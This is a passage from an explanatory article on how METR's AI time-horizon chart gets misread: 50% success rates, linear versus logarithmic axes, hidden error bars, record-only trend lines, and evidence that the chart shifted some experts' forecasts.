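Coverage of the chart also tends to omit the success rate. The New York Times feature described the tasks as ones an agent could complete "reliably", while the Sky report pointed out that a model at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds. How much this matters depends on the use. In May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Gary Marcus's newsletter, argued that a 50% success rate can be extremely useful if someone checks every result and discards the failures. If the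 output goes straight to customers, it said, a company needs somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

Others read the chart as a forecast for all jobs. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) lists this as the first myth about the chart, and The New York Times also corrected it, noting that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research. Even within software, a doubled horizon does not mean that an AI is "twice as good." Kwa explains that it does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

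Sceptics have read too much into METR's work as well. In a 2025 trial, developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Some critics treated this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. By early 2026, METR thought the tools probably sped developers up by about 20%.

MIT Technology Review, which had already called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", returned to it on 20 November 2026. It attributed the misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures, according to Newsroom America, which summarised the article twice that day. Both summaries repeat METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the finding alone could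 give the false impression that models were not improving at this task. Both summaries also give the original plot's doubling time as four months, although the 2025 paper put it at about seven months.

### The same five numbers on two axes

Lee lists five horizons from METR's chart. The table places them on two imaginary charts, each 20 cm tall. The linear chart starts at zero, and the logarithmic one starts at 30 seconds.

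| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0.1 cm | 5.7 cm |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.1 cm | 12.1 cm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 5 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On the linear chart, the line is almost flat for two years, and then three-quarters of the rise comes in the last six months. Any steady doubling produces this shape on a linear scale, though it looks as if something dramatic has just happened. A linear chart drawn in August 2025, with GPT-5 at the top, would have put o1 at 4.4 cm and shown a similarly steep rise.

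The logarithmic chart is better for judging whether growth has sped up. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1 and about every three months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the line bends upwards. But readers who don't notice the logarithmic axis will misjudge the size of each increase. The step from 30 seconds to 4 minutes is taller than the step from 3 hours to 12 hours, although it adds three and a half minutes of human work, compared with nine hours for the later step.

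Equal steps on a logarithmic axis may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of 2023 and 2024 models passed through this range, so part of the climb from GPT-4 to o1 may reflect the tasks more than the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

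Leaving out the error bars has a larger effect. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, but Lee found that readers of METR's page saw it only when they hovered over the dot. The bar would run from 8 to 110 cm on the linear chart, far above the top of the page, and from 17.6 to 24.7 cm on the logarithmic chart. If the true horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be eight months, and there would be no apparent acceleration. If it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be about six weeks.

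The choice of success rate also changes the height. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes would be at 1.9 cm on the linear chart, while its 50% horizon is at 20 cm. foxphilip argues that the similar shape of METR's 80% chart shows that the trend holds at higher reliability. This is weaker support than it seems because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so, as Kwa warns, the 80% figures are not fully independent estimates.

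Many trend lines, including Epoch AI's for its capabilities index, go only through models that set a record. This is reasonable for a chart of the frontier, but it hides disappointing releases and favours models whose scores were overestimated by chance. Suppose two models have the same true time horizon, and each estimate has independent errors with a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, which Kwa gives as typical of older models. The higher estimate becomes the record and is on average about 20% too high. If more developers compete near the frontier each year, this error grows and makes the line slightly too steep.

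### Evidence that charts change beliefs

People often share charts that support what they already think, so wide sharing does not show that a chart persuaded anyone. The New York Times found some readers studying METR's chart for this kind of confirmation. Better evidence of persuasion comes from people who recorded one belief before seeing new data and a different one afterward.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and it was only part of her reason for the change. She also cited the underlying results, in which the model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer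 than eight hours at least once, and separate projects in which agents had written a browser and a compiler.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November also changed forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project. thezvi reports that many people shortened their timelines, although he made only minor changes because he had already expected rapid progress. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the assessment changed some experts' minds. The assessment is a long report with several kinds of evidence, so these accounts don't show the effect of any single chart.

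Joel Becker of METR told Sky News that he stopped paying into a pension once he understood the trend in AI development. He takes the data seriously, but he helps produce them and knows far more than a typical reader.

These examples come from people who follow AI for a living, and there is little evidence about anyone else. None comes from an official who describes changing a policy because of the chart. foxphilip recommends the chart to policymakers but gives no example of one whose view it changed. Experiments with charts of COVID-19 cases have found that readers understand logarithmic axes less well than linear ones, but they are weak evidence about how people read METR's chart, whose vertical axis is also unfamiliar. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the five values above on a linear or logarithmic axis, with or without the interval, and ask them to predict the next value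 and say which jobs AI could do.

### For and against simple charts

Before METR's chart, people discussed AI progress using separate benchmarks that each saturated within a few years. Second Thoughts points out that nobody could connect their results into one long trend. METR put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same axis, in a unit that readers know from their own work. foxphilip argues that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should probably follow this one.

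A simple chart also gives critics something specific to criticize. Nathan Witkin objected to the way METR timed people, Fithian recomputed the horizons, and Ramez Naam compared them with records from inside OpenAI and Google. One reader of Witkin's article replied that the graph should still change people's views somewhat. The newsletter Natural 20 similarly defended the slope, arguing that capability would still be doubling every few months if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 7 hours instead of 14.5.

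This defence is strong for someone who wants to know whether AI is improving quickly at well-defined software tasks, but much weaker for a manager deciding whether to hand a job to AI or an investor comparing two models released a month apart. Kwa himself thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model beats the previous best by 10% or 20%.

Thompson objects that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision". Corrections also spread more slowly than the original number. METR announced a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and lowered it to about 12 in March, but Thompson's essay of 17 March still gave more than 14. Witkin blames METR for part of the problem and calls the wording of its first announcement misleading.

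Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. That would help specialists, but most people who see the chart in a post won't open a second plot. For them, METR could draw the interval around every dot and label the vertical axis "succeeds half the time, software tasks only", so that screenshots include the label.
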